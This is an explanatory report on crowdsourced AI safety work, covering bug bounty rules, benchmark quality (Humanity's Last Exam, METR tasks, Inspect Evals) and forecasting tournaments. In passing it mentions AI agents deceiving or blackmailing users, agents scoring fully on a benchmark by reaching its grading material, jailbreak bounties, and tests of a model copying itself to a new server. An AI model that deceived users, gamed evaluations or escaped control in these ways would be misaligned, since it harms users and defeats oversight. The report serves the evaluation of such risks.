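A stricter reviewer could require a result that an attack with a 50% success rate would produce less than one time in 20. This takes at least five runs, all successful, because such an attack has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding five times in a row. With more runs, the attack could fail some of them and still meet the standard.

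| Runs | Successes needed | Chance of passing if the attack works 60% of the time | Chance of passing if it works 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 80% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | Almost 100% |

Twenty runs are enough for an attack that works most of the time, but one that works only 60% of the time needs roughly 160 runs to have an 80% chance of passing. Checking that many runs is still easy if a computer can detect the harmful action, but very tedious if a person has to read each transcript.

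Suppose somebody sees a harmful behaviour once in 10,000 runs. The best estimate of its rate is 0.01%, and even the top of a 95% confidence interval is only about 0.06%. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it near 50%, so the behaviour can never satisfy the rule, however harmful it is. At the estimated rate, a product that handled ten million such requests a day would show the behaviour about 1,000 times a day.

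The rule does save reviewers a lot of work, since they would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this behaviour again. A better rule for rare behaviour might combine how often it happens, how many people are exposed and how bad the result is. OpenAI seems to leave some room for this. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, quotes OpenAI's program page as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher shows that they are not a fluke. Five sightings in 50,000 runs might show that, but one in 10,000 wouldn't.

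### A panel, and a portfolio of examples

Rethink Priorities describes OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, in which people on an internal panel judged 1,500 entries. They gave equal weight to three criteria: what an entry taught OpenAI about harm in ordinary use, whether it was novel or improved OpenAI's understanding of the system, and whether it suggested new ways to collect feedback from more people. Twenty entries won $500 each in credits for OpenAI's models.

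One researcher thought OpenAI had learned nothing valuable from the entries, although they supplied more examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed how OpenAI had set up the contest, and would in future require each entrant to submit a set of examples that all show the same issue.

Such a requirement would help a panel distinguish a pattern from a single odd answer, and would shift work from the reviewers to the contributor. It would also exclude ordinary users who have seen one alarming failure but don't know how to produce another. Rare failures would be hard to submit for the same reason as under a 50% rule. A panel could instead accept a single example when the potential harm is serious and do the follow-up runs itself, but this would increase the cost of review.

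### What the companies pay for

By mid-2026 the three largest American developers were paying for reports of quite different kinds of problems. OpenAI's safety bounty mostly covers agents that do damage, along with leaks of proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI handles the most dangerous ones through separate biology bounties. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 in the safety bounty for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations for a fix.

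Anthropic pays mainly for universal jailbreaks. After the June dispute, it also opened a HackerOne program for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking.

According to the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google pays for reports of flaws that let an attacker make one of its AI products take a harmful action, leak a user's private data, or steal a model. Rewards depend on both the flaw and the importance of the product. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text, or for false statements the model makes up.

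| Program | What earns the top reward | Top reward | What falls outside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, safety | A severe, reproducible problem with a suggested fix | $7,500 | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | One prompt that clears every question | $50,000 since July 2026 | Methods that need several prompts, except for discretionary awards |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | One method that works across a fixed set of biology questions | $35,000 | Narrow jailbreaks, or most of their value |
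| Google, AI products | A serious attack on one of its most important products | $20,000 | Forbidden text and made-up facts |

### Are these bounties too narrow?

The critique argues that all three companies pay for too little. It reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had made six awards since July 2025, and that the average award over the previous three months was $250. Because $250 is the minimum, every award in those months must have been $250.

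The starting date is doubtful because OpenAI announced the program as new on 25 March 2026. The six awards may therefore cover about three months instead of almost a year, though six would still be a small number for a company with so many users. The critique's most likely explanation is that the products are robust, but it also suggests that too few people know about the program or that OpenAI interprets the rules strictly to save money. Unlike curl, OpenAI doesn't disclose which reports it accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

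The critique also calls the 50% rule far too demanding, because terrorists would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. But the announcement applies the rule only to hijacked agents and leaked data, and jailbreaks aren't part of that program. The objection is stronger for the attacks the rule does cover, because attackers who can reach thousands of agents don't need a reliable attack.

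There is a good case for keeping these programs narrow. If they paid a bounty for every forbidden answer, reviewers would have to screen an almost unlimited supply of rude jokes and facts that can be found with a search engine, and the work would soon outweigh the benefit. OpenAI also describes forbidden content as hard to address with ordinary security fixes. Even when a fix is possible, it can make the product worse. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. If Anthropic did this for every minor jailbreak, its users would lose a lot of useful help for very little added safety.

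The case is weaker for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as an agent deceiving or blackmailing its user. The critique calls for every company to pay for evidence of this. OpenAI might consider it under its rule for other harmful actions by agents, or as a flaw outside the listed categories. Such a flaw may earn a reward if it opens a direct path to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". No one knows of a discrete fix for a tendency to deceive, so contributors might find it hardest to get paid for reporting the failures that developers understand least.

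The critique suggests letting language models grade the submissions so that a bounty can handle a wider scope. This carries a risk, because contributors to Anthropic's first bounty found ways to score points without extracting much dangerous information.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities tried to predict how such programs would do, estimating that ordinary bug bounties attract about one participant per $50 of prize money. Anthropic's public demo announced $30,000 in prizes and drew one participant per $88. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena each drew one per $86, so the estimate was a little optimistic but close.

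The report also predicted that AI bounties would achieve less than ordinary ones, because developers can't fix a model as quickly as a program. Separate classifiers have made this less true, since Anthropic needed only about two weeks to block the technique in the Amazon report. The report further predicted that single submissions would rarely teach developers much, and that bounties would be more useful for showing which kinds of attack are common. Anthropic's experience fits this fairly well. Further testing of its first classifiers revealed two broad classes of attack, and the company redesigned the system to deal with them.

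Companies have not adopted the design that Rethink Priorities ranked highest, which has an independent threshold and rewards of up to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own questions, grade the answers and offer at most $50,000. Rethink Priorities also warned that private bounties could keep the public from seeing striking examples of danger, because contributors who might have published them would take the money instead. According to the critique, both companies' biology bounties require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

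## Crowdsourced tests of AI systems

OpenAI and Anthropic write the questions for their own bounties. In other programs, outsiders write the questions, the answers and the marking code. Organisers then have to check that the code runs, the answers are right, and the test measures what its author claims.

A computer can run a test's code, but checking an answer requires somebody who could have solved the question. The claim about what the test measures needs an argument and evidence. Suppose a contributor submits 50 virology questions as a test of whether a model could help somebody start an epidemic. Even if the marking script works and a virologist agrees with every answer, somebody still has to show that a model that can answer these questions would be of real help, for instance by comparing how beginners do in a laboratory with and without it.

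### How a question got into Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known crowdsourced test is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older exams. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions.

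The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which an academic may value more than $500.

Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a worked solution. The answer had to be multiple-choice or short enough for a machine to mark. Before any reviewer saw the question, four to six leading models of the time tried to answer it. A short-answer question went to reviewers only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go to reviewers even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check.

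Reviewers with graduate degrees then read each question one to three times, mainly to help the author improve it. This left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, organisers and reviewers picked the 2,500 public questions and a private set used to detect models that have learned the public ones.

Phan and colleagues write that reviewers checked whether a question followed the guidelines and were not expected to verify the whole solution. Nobody else in the process had to solve the question either. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. Having two experts each spend two hours fully checking each of the 13,000 questions, at $50 an hour, would have cost $2.6 million, about five times the prize pool.

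A model judge marks the finished exam by comparing each answer with the key. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key's. This probably makes its marking reliable, but it will follow the key even when the key is wrong.

### Why the filter collects wrong answers

The filter keeps questions for which models' answers differ from the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter.

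Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and the models solve 80% of the other 900. Filtering out the questions that the models answer correctly according to the key removes 720 sound questions and leaves 180. All 100 faulty questions also remain, as long as no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 10% to about 36% (100 of 280).

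In general, if a share *e* of the keys are wrong and the models solve a share *a* of the sound questions, the faulty share after filtering is *e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)). Better models make it worse:

| Share of sound questions that models solve | Questions left out of 1,000 | Share of those with a wrong key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 50% | 550 | 18% |
| 80% | 280 | 36% |
| 95% | 145 | 69% |

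Adding more models to the filter has the same effect, because a correct answer from any one of them removes a sound short-answer question. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that models never match a wrong key. If they matched it 10% of the time, the 36% would fall to 33%.

In HLE, about 19% of attempts got past the models. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, about 2,100 questions would be faulty, equal to 16% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. This is a rough estimate, since some attempts were probably new versions of the same question. But it means that even careful experts who make a mistake in one question out of 33 would be enough to produce a high error rate after filtering.

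The filter also gives contributors misleading feedback. Someone who made a sign error learns that the best models failed, just as someone who wrote an excellent question does. Both now have a chance at $5,000 and little reason to recheck their solutions.

The filter is still a cheap way to find the questions that most need an expert. In the example, about one in three of the 280 surviving questions has a wrong key, compared with one in ten before filtering, so it is a mistake to accept them without an expert's check.

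### What the audits found

Phan and colleagues ran two audits before release, each on 200 questions. They recruited students from top American universities to solve the questions in full. The auditors, the organisers and the question's author worked through any disagreement until they all agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with faults like those it had found, such as open-ended questions and ones that depended on rounded numbers. Their final estimate was that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. After release, they opened a bug bounty for errors in the exam and verified each report by hand.

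FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, then used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder reports that FutureHouse found about 29% had answers that published research showed to be incorrect or misleading. It released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

Phan and colleagues replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which put the disagreement rate at about 18%. The rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. They argue that single reviewers object too quickly, because in several cases another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter in the question writer's favour. They add that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, while outside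 reviewers looked for proof that the answer was true.

Those points are fair and explain much of the gap. A weaker argument in the paper is that outsiders can't easily confirm some answers from the literature because the questions draw on contributors' own experiments. But the same paper describes every answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the contributor can confirm an answer, the organisers are accepting it without independent verification.

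In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models made eight attempts at each question. The team's own experts then decided which questions to accept unchanged. Two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and the team's experts settled the final wording.

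| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phan and colleagues | A sample of 200 from the whole exam | 15.4% disputed |
| Phan and colleagues | A biology, chemistry and health subset | 18% disputed, or 25% if one expert's objection is enough |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry questions | About 29% incorrect or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | 27% accepted unchanged, 46% repaired, 28% uncertain |

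The last row doesn't mean that 73% of the answers were wrong, because many repairs concerned only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. For most of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested, the score gain over the whole exam was about 26% as large as the gain on questions with a repaired wording or answer. Only those repairs can change a score, so they must have affected about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of these repairs fixed formatting errors. Another 28% of questions remained uncertain, often in subjects such as engineering and the humanities where the reviewers could not settle who was right.

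On the questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. The reviewers used disagreement with the models as a warning sign, but they can't have adopted any one model's answers very often, because no model got much more than half of the repaired questions right.

The errors affected the ranking much less. In the full comparison, scores rose by 8 to 12 points and all seven models stayed in the same order. Readers could have used the faulty exam to find the best model, but they would have underestimated how close the models were to expert level.

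One repair shows how hard it can be to say that an answer is wrong. The question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another decides how much of the draft to accept. It asked how much should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because two kinds of calculation on a graphics chip can give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly all of it, on the grounds that the question was about the algorithm and not the hardware. That seems right for a theory question, but an engineer who had seen the discrepancy happen might defend the original answer, which reflects the kind of practical knowledge that HLE set out to include.

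### METR asks a person to try the task

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, wanted evidence that a person could do each task, whereas HLE filtered for questions that models failed.

METR's *Introduction* explains that its bounty was meant to collect tasks for measuring dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in a network or copying oneself to a new server. In its original call, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally for some that would take more than 20. A small defect in a task that long can waste a lot of work and can make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

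A contributor began with a written specification. METR's *Specification* suggests covering what the task tests, the files and tools available to the agent, the exact prompt, the steps in a solution, the time and cost for a human, and the scoring. METR promised comments within a few days and advised contributors to get them before building anything. Contributors could then consider whether the task would measure anything useful before spending time on the code.

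METR's *Quality Assurance* required someone other than the task's author to attempt the task. The tester needed reasonable skill in the field, the same resources as an AI agent, and no inside knowledge of the solution. They timed their work, logged progress about every half hour, and answered a set of review questions afterwards. METR's examples of problems this should catch are a missing file that makes the task impossible and a loophole in the rules that lets an agent cheat.

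A model filter would miss the first of these defects, an impossible task, because no model can complete one. A human trial reveals it almost immediately. Trials are probably worse at finding loopholes, since a tester who is doing the task honestly has no reason to look for one.

METR made exceptions for some tasks. If a task came from a homework assignment that the contributor had once completed, there was already evidence that it was fair, so the contributor only had to check the technical set-up. They did this partly by submitting a wrong solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, and confirming that each was scored correctly. For very long tasks, the tester could read the instructions, explore the environment, describe a plan and then work with hints.

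METR paid $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need, so a good ten-hour task earned about $3,000. Time spent waiting for a computer did not count. Repeated or untested steps could earn less, and an especially good task could earn a bonus of up to 50%. The lower rate for untested steps gave contributors a reason to test everything, and METR did not have to reject partly tested tasks.

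A weakness of the scheme was that the task's author chose the tester and the two could split the bounty however they liked, so both gained if the task passed or if the tester took longer. METR made the final time estimate at its own discretion and could run its own trial. These checks would have limited the problem but also returned work to METR.

METR paid out more than $100,000, enough for about 330 hours of tasks at the base rate. It stopped accepting submissions in November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* says the pause is indefinite but doesn't explain it, and invites people to submit task ideas or build tasks as paid contractors. One plausible reading is that METR still valued outsiders' ideas but had found it easier to choose builders in advance than to check strangers' work.

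### A prize for tests that larger models fail

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. A computer could do almost all the work of confirming that a task had this property. Larger models usually do better, and an exception might reveal a fault in how developers train models that would get worse as the models grew.

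In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe the contest they ran. Contributors submitted a set of test questions and an explanation of why the result mattered. Beforehand, they could run the questions on public models of several sizes to see whether scores fell as the models got larger. The organisers then ran the questions on further models, including private ones from DeepMind and Anthropic. This made it harder to win with questions that only one company's models happened to get wrong.

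Reviewers judged the rest, such as whether the task was important and surprising, and whether the questions really covered the ability that the contributor had described. Out of nearly a hundred entries, none won the $100,000 grand prize or a $20,000 second prize. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. HLE had promised money to its best 550 questions however good they turned out to be, whereas this contest held to a fixed standard and kept most of its money. (Later in the report come research prizes in which a panel does all of the judging.)

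Most of the winning results soon stopped holding as models grew. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google tried the eleven winning tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Scores still fell with size on only four tasks. On six, they fell at first and then rose. In one winning task, a model had to judge whether somebody had been right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome had gone against those odds. Larger models had increasingly judged by the outcome, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that GPT-4 reversed this trend.

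The automatic check was correct, since scores did fall across the models that existed in 2022. But the contest was interesting because of what this pattern seemed to imply about larger models, and no automatic check could test that until those models existed.

### An open register and its rules

Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests that run on the UK AI Security Institute's software. Contributions to it used to be checked thoroughly and are now checked lightly. The institute started the collection in 2024 with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, and the London non-profit Generality Labs now maintains it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) counted more than 70 tests in mid-2025, and by May 2026 there were over 120.

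Under the older rules in Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, contributors had to report on whether the test's name, data and scoring were valid. They also had to analyse a random sample of up to 100 transcripts from each model that took the test. The maintainers recommended using AI agents for this work and warned contributors against attempting it alone. A human maintainer then read the code.

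On 8 May 2026 the project stopped accepting code for new tests. Contributors now keep their test in their own public repository and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that only thorough checks can give users the reliable tests they want, but that requiring such checks for every submission creates "unreasonable amounts of friction". The project also made the change because the growing number of tests in one package kept needing conflicting versions of other software.

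The current rules in Inspect Evals' guide to the register divide the work like this:

| What the register checks | What does the checking | Can it block a submission? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file has the right format, the code is public, the exact version exists and the name is free | Code | Yes, and nobody can override it |
| The test has questions and a scorer, and its description matches the code | Claude | Yes, unless a maintainer overrides it |
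| The code does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords | Claude | Yes, unless a maintainer overrides it |
| A similar test already exists | Claude | No, it only gives a warning |
| The test measures what it claims to | Nobody has to | No |

Contributors can appeal if they think Claude blocked them by mistake. The security check matters more here than in a question-writing contest, because users download a stranger's code and run it on their own machines.

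Checking the description only partly covers the last row. A contributor could accurately describe a test as "200 multiple-choice questions about honesty", and the score might still be poor evidence of whether a model is honest. The maintainers plan to show users how well each test follows the existing validity guidelines. This leaves the decision to users, which is reasonable for researchers who will read the code anyway, but a journalist or civil servant who finds a test in an official-looking list may assume that somebody has checked it.

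The maintainers are stricter about changes to the tests they already host. By November 2026, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) limited these to pre-approved contributors. Anyone else who finds a fault has to upload the logs of a run that demonstrates it, much as curl asks for a reproducer. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the project prefers tests that come from a credible organisation, have published results to compare against, and are still hard for leading models. It generally does not accept tests by individuals without outside publication or adoption.

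### Tests that run perfectly and still mislead

Even tests from well-known groups can run without errors and give the wrong result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined popular tests of AI agents. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, counted empty responses as successes. In SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, an agent could access the material used for marking and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests whether AI can write fast code for graphics chips, used too few unusual inputs and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31%.

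Following METR's advice to submit a deliberately bad solution would have caught the first of these in minutes. A program can do this automatically for every new test by submitting nothing, or the same answer every time, and rejecting the test if the score is high. The programming loophole is harder to find in advance because somebody has to think of the cheat. The old Inspect Evals rule about reading transcripts is useful here, provided that people read the successes as well as the failures, because an agent that has found a loophole looks the same in the results table as a very good agent.

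HLE's organisers partly automated a check on what their exam measures. To exclude questions that anybody could answer with a quick web search, they gave each question to models with and without search tools. If a model succeeded only with search, a person reviewed the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. A person still had to judge whether a question was a fair test of expertise, but the automatic step reduced the number of questions to review.

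Scores can also mislead because of how organisers selected the questions. The models in HLE's filter were bound to do badly, since contributors had discarded most of the questions those models could answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design, but the effect seems to have been modest. DeepSeek R1, which was not in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text questions, while OpenAI's o1, which was, scored 8.0% on the full set. Except for those with wrong answer keys, the questions were hard for that whole generation of models. Scores on benchmarks built from competition attacks similarly depend on which models the attacks first beat.

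Phan and colleagues say a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently. They also banned questions about weapons of mass destruction. HLE scores therefore give a safety researcher some information about the pace of progress and almost none about any particular danger.

### How long a test stays useful

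In less than two years, AI systems went from failing nearly all of HLE to solving most of it. The best score in the first comparison was about 8%. GPT-5 reached 25% in 2025, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

At that level, if 15.4% of keys are wrong and models never match them, wrong keys would account for roughly 60% of the questions that Fable 5.2 still misses, and a perfect model would score about 85%. This is the same as the filtering calculation, but with a stronger model in the filter. The error rate hardly mattered when models scored 8%, but it can now determine which of two leading models scores higher.

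The organisers expected this and planned HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating with corrections and new questions, for when models approached the limit set by errors. They have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, but models could already answer most of them when it came out. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. The margin of error on such a score is still only about three points, so cutting the exam from 2,500 questions to 1,000 loses little precision.

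A test can also lose its value if models have trained on it. METR told contributors to keep their tasks off the public web and away from AI assistants that might train on them. HLE keeps some questions private for the same reason. The Inspect Evals register, however, accepts only tests whose code is public.

Keeping questions secret prevents outsiders from correcting them. FutureHouse and Alibaba's team found so many faults in HLE because they could download it. Nobody outside can check a private set this way, even though its questions went through the same filter and short reviews. The organisers could hire a few experts under a confidentiality agreement to solve the private questions in full, which would sacrifice very little secrecy.

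Some tests break when the websites they use change. OSWorld asks agents to use ordinary software and websites, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had made its web-browser section underestimate an agent's performance by 28%. The Inspect Evals register records the exact version of each test's code so that later edits can't change the results unnoticed, but this doesn't protect tests from changes to outside websites.

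Once every leading model can answer an exam question, the question no longer helps to compare them. A test of a dangerous ability also stops distinguishing a model from its successors once the model passes, but the developer has then learned what the test was designed to find out. For example, if a model copies itself to a new server in one of METR's tasks, the developer knows that it has this ability.

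## Forecasting tournaments, where the check comes later

Forecasts can't be scored until their outcomes are known, whereas a test question has a right answer when its author submits it, even if the author got it wrong. Once the outcomes are known, a spreadsheet can score a million forecasts as easily as ten.

### Why the Brier score makes honesty pay

Many tournaments use the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

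Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance. Reporting 60% brings a penalty of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 80% lowers the first penalty to 0.04 but raises the second to 0.64, so the expected penalty rises to 0.28.

A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if *r* equals *p*. Statisticians call a formula with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

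The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, and so would do better by claiming certainty.

Other proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently from the Brier score. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), an event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 51%. The Brier score slightly favours the second, who is off by 19 points instead of 20, but another common rule favours the first.

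The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who called it 1% likely gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, and one who called it 0.01% likely gets 1.00. Metaculus uses logarithms in its scoring, and under a logarithmic rule the second forecaster's penalty would be twice the first's. A logarithmic rule seems a better fit for safety work, where dismissing a real danger is about the worst mistake a forecaster can make.

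### How many questions separate skill from luck

Suppose the true chance is 60% on every question in a tournament. One forecaster always says 60% and another always says 70%. The second scores better by 0.07 when an event happens, and the first scores better by 0.13 when it doesn't. On average, the first forecaster comes out ahead by 0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01 per question.

Luck on each question has a standard deviation of 0.098, about ten times the better forecaster's expected lead of 0.01. After *n* questions, the expected lead is 0.01*n*, while the standard error, the typical size of the luck in the total, is 0.098√*n*. The expected lead reaches two standard errors at about 380 questions. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about one time in eight.

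The number of questions needed is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *d* is the size of the worse forecaster's error. Halving the error therefore quadruples the number:

| Error on every question, if the true chance is 60% | Independent questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 30 points | 43 |
| 20 points | 96 |
| 10 points | 384 |
| 5 points | 1,536 |

Real tournaments need even more questions, because their questions are rarely independent. For example, ten questions about inflation in ten countries may all depend on the price of oil.

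### When only the winner gets paid

A proper scoring rule encourages people to forecast honestly if they want a good score, but in most tournaments they want to beat everybody else's score, so the rule may not keep them honest.

Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for a prize. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 20% chance by the first forecaster's own estimate. Reporting 95% instead would raise that forecaster's chance of winning to 80%, because the first would then win if the event happens. Misreporting therefore quadruples the chance of winning, even though it worsens the expected Brier score.

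In 2017, Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, ran one on the results of a college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Kaggle had presumably hoped for the most accurate forecasts, but some of his effort went into predicting rivals.

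Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They propose a lottery instead, in which each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. The organiser raises or lowers that chance according to how the forecaster's score compares with the average of the others. In the example with two forecasters, honesty is now slightly better than exaggeration. The forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

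The lottery is bad at finding the best forecaster, whose chance of winning can never exceed 2/*n*, or 2% with 100 entrants. For independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose running a separate lottery on each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the lotteries add a lot of randomness. In the earlier example of the forecasters who say 60% and 70%, the better one would need about 40,000 questions to get two standard errors ahead, roughly a hundred times as many as with ordinary scoring.

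An organiser could instead pay everybody according to their score. This keeps the incentives right, but it requires many small payments and attracts less publicity than one big prize. Another defence of ordinary contests is that exaggeration may do little harm if the organiser only wants the crowd's average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, but they argue that better ways of combining forecasts beat the simple average and can make use of honest reports.

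### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on how to run a forecasting crowd comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began in 2011. Five university-based groups competed to forecast world events, such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by a given date. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different working conditions, so its organisers could measure which conditions helped.

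*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years and 199 questions. The project started with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Some got about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Some worked alone, while others shared information and criticised each other's reasoning in online teams. The project paid each person $150 in the first year and $250 in the second regardless of accuracy, so nobody could earn more by exaggerating, though leaderboards did show the best scores.

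After the first year, the organisers put the top 60 forecasters, about 2%, in five elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if their first-year results had been luck.

The table gives second-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score with values twice as large as those of the common version, so always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

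| Group | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Some of this advantage probably came from the encouragement of being in a good team with a flattering name. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Forecasting Tournaments* that they hadn't yet tested how well ordinary forecasters would do with the same encouragement.

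Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best combined forecast beat the simple average of its control group by 60% and the other research groups by 40%. They credit recruitment, training, and better working environments with gains of about 10% each. The largest single gain, another 35% over an unweighted average, came from better statistical methods applied after people had finished forecasting.

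The main statistical adjustment was to make the average more extreme. Suppose ten people all say 70%, each for a different reason. Somebody who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. An algorithm can approximate this by turning the average into odds, 7 to 3, and squaring them to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. Squaring is only an example, and the size of the adjustment has to be tuned. If all ten people had read the same newspaper article, the adjustment would make the combined forecast overconfident. Metaculus has a simpler standard method for yes-or-no questions, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

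These results are strong evidence that organisers can find and improve forecasters for short-term questions. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI risk

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for forecasts over much longer periods, up to the end of the century. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

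The organisers hoped to learn whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, but on AI the participants mostly couldn't. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and the two groups' views barely converged.

By 2025 some of the short-range questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

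| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

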